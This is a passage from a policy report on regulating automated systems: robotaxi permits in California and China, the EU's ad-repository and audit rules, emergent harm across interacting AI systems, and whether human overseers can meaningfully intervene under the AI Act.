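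The DMV has also gained milder penalties. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked traffic in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now limit the number of cars, their hours or their area, or require a person on board. A regulator is more likely to use a power that doesn't shut down the whole business.

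New reporting duties should help it decide when to do so. A company must report when a car becomes stuck in a traffic lane and whether several of its cars were stuck at the same time, which is the right information for detecting a common-cause failure. But the definition of "stuck" covers only cars that somebody had to retrieve or drive away. A Waymo that blocks a junction for ten minutes and moves off after getting an answer from remote assistance would not count, and many of the 1,593 stops may have been like this.

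### China's freeze on permits

China responded to the Wuhan stoppage by halting new permits across the industry. As Gioino explains, companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* adds that the pause prompted companies to review their operations.

According to Tessier, the authorities resumed issuing test licences after nearly three months, so the freeze has at least partly ended. It is less clear whether every company can expand its commercial fleet again.

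A permit freeze acts on fleet companies rather than individual cars, which suits a fault in shared software. But it leaves existing cars on the road and holds back companies that may not have the fault. Including those companies is easier to justify while nobody knows the cause, since they may have made the same design choice. Without an explanation from Baidu, outsiders cannot judge whether licensing resumed because the problem was solved.

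In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety law for driverless cars, and a bill to create one was still a draft, according to Gioino. A city outside California may therefore lack an equivalent power to clear a fleet from an emergency.

### Public ads and private auctions

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the advertising platform itself. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must publish a searchable repository of ads and keep each ad there for a year after it last appeared. Each entry includes the ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting choices and how many people it reached.

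These platforms must also assess each year whether their services, including the systems that select ads, create systemic risks such as discrimination. They must reduce the risks they find and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and impose temporary measures in urgent cases. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for defects in its ad repository.

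A researcher can use a repository to find a housing ad whose advertiser excluded certain groups. The repository is much less useful when the advertiser targeted everyone and the auction produced a skewed audience, because the law does not require platforms to publish predictions, bids or the race of the people reached. An auditor can ask for internal data, but the Act sets no numerical limit on skewed delivery, unlike Meta's settlement with the US government.

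A repository also would not have exposed Meta's overspending fault in 2023, because it shows which ads ran but not what each sale cost, and a yearly audit would have come far too late.

### Harm that arises between systems

Suppose 40 companies each use AI to control 50 megawatts of batteries. A regulator who tests one system finds that switching 50 megawatts is harmless. Then the electricity price drops, and all 40 start charging in the same minute, adding 2,000 megawatts of demand. Every system has worked as its developer intended, so a duty to prevent malfunctions in individual systems would not have prevented the surge.

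Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think the AI Act has a general weakness in assuming that a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. AI agents fit none of these assumptions well. Most count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not classed as high-risk, because that classification depends mainly on their intended use. When several companies build and run the agents, responsibility is also divided among them, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many hands" problem.

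The 2026 amendments deal with part of this. The maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. But the 40 battery companies don't supply one another and may never have had any contact.

Sector regulators can already cover much of this gap because they hold an operator responsible for the whole outcome. An American transmission operator must keep its area reliable whether the trouble comes from a storm, a broken transformer or 40 battery programs. The US Department of Transportation penalised Southwest for how it treated stranded passengers without having to settle which scheduling program was at fault. This approach avoids arguments about whether a program is AI and leaves the choice of remedy to engineers who know the system.

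Legal responsibility works best where one organisation can see and control the whole system. Spain's grid operator could not observe or control most small solar installations, so making the operator legally responsible for them would not have been enough. Penalties can also come late. The Spanish regulator expected to finish many of its cases almost two years after the blackout.

On city streets, nobody is responsible for the combined effect of navigation apps, traffic signals and several robotaxi fleets. A geofencing order partly addresses this because an official can send the same order to every fleet in an area. But the order does not apply to navigation apps, which could keep routing ordinary drivers onto the street that the robotaxis have just left.

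The AI Act could add most in cases like this, where no sector regulator covers the whole system. But route advice mainly serves convenience and efficiency, and the Commission's draft excludes traffic-optimisation systems that don't directly change how traffic is managed.

### Overseers who cannot intervene

A company could formally comply with an oversight duty by naming an overseer who has no real chance of correcting the system. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act's oversight provisions appear ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Article 14 describes what an overseer should be able to do but sets no minimum time for the overseer to act. It also does not define a safe stop, which for an orchestration layer involves more than switching off the software.

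Rules for particular industries are more specific. NERC's standards give control rooms the authority to issue instructions and require that they be warned when their alarms fail. California sets a time limit of 30 seconds for answering a call and two minutes for directing a fleet. An inspector can check these duties by timing responses and reviewing logs.

European regulators could write similar tests into the missing standards. For a system that controls traffic lights, an inspector might introduce a fault during a drill and ask the named overseer to correct it without calling a manager. If the overseer cannot do so before traffic backs up to the next junction, the company should have to add an automatic limit or give up some of the automation, because otherwise the overseer would mainly be there to take the blame.
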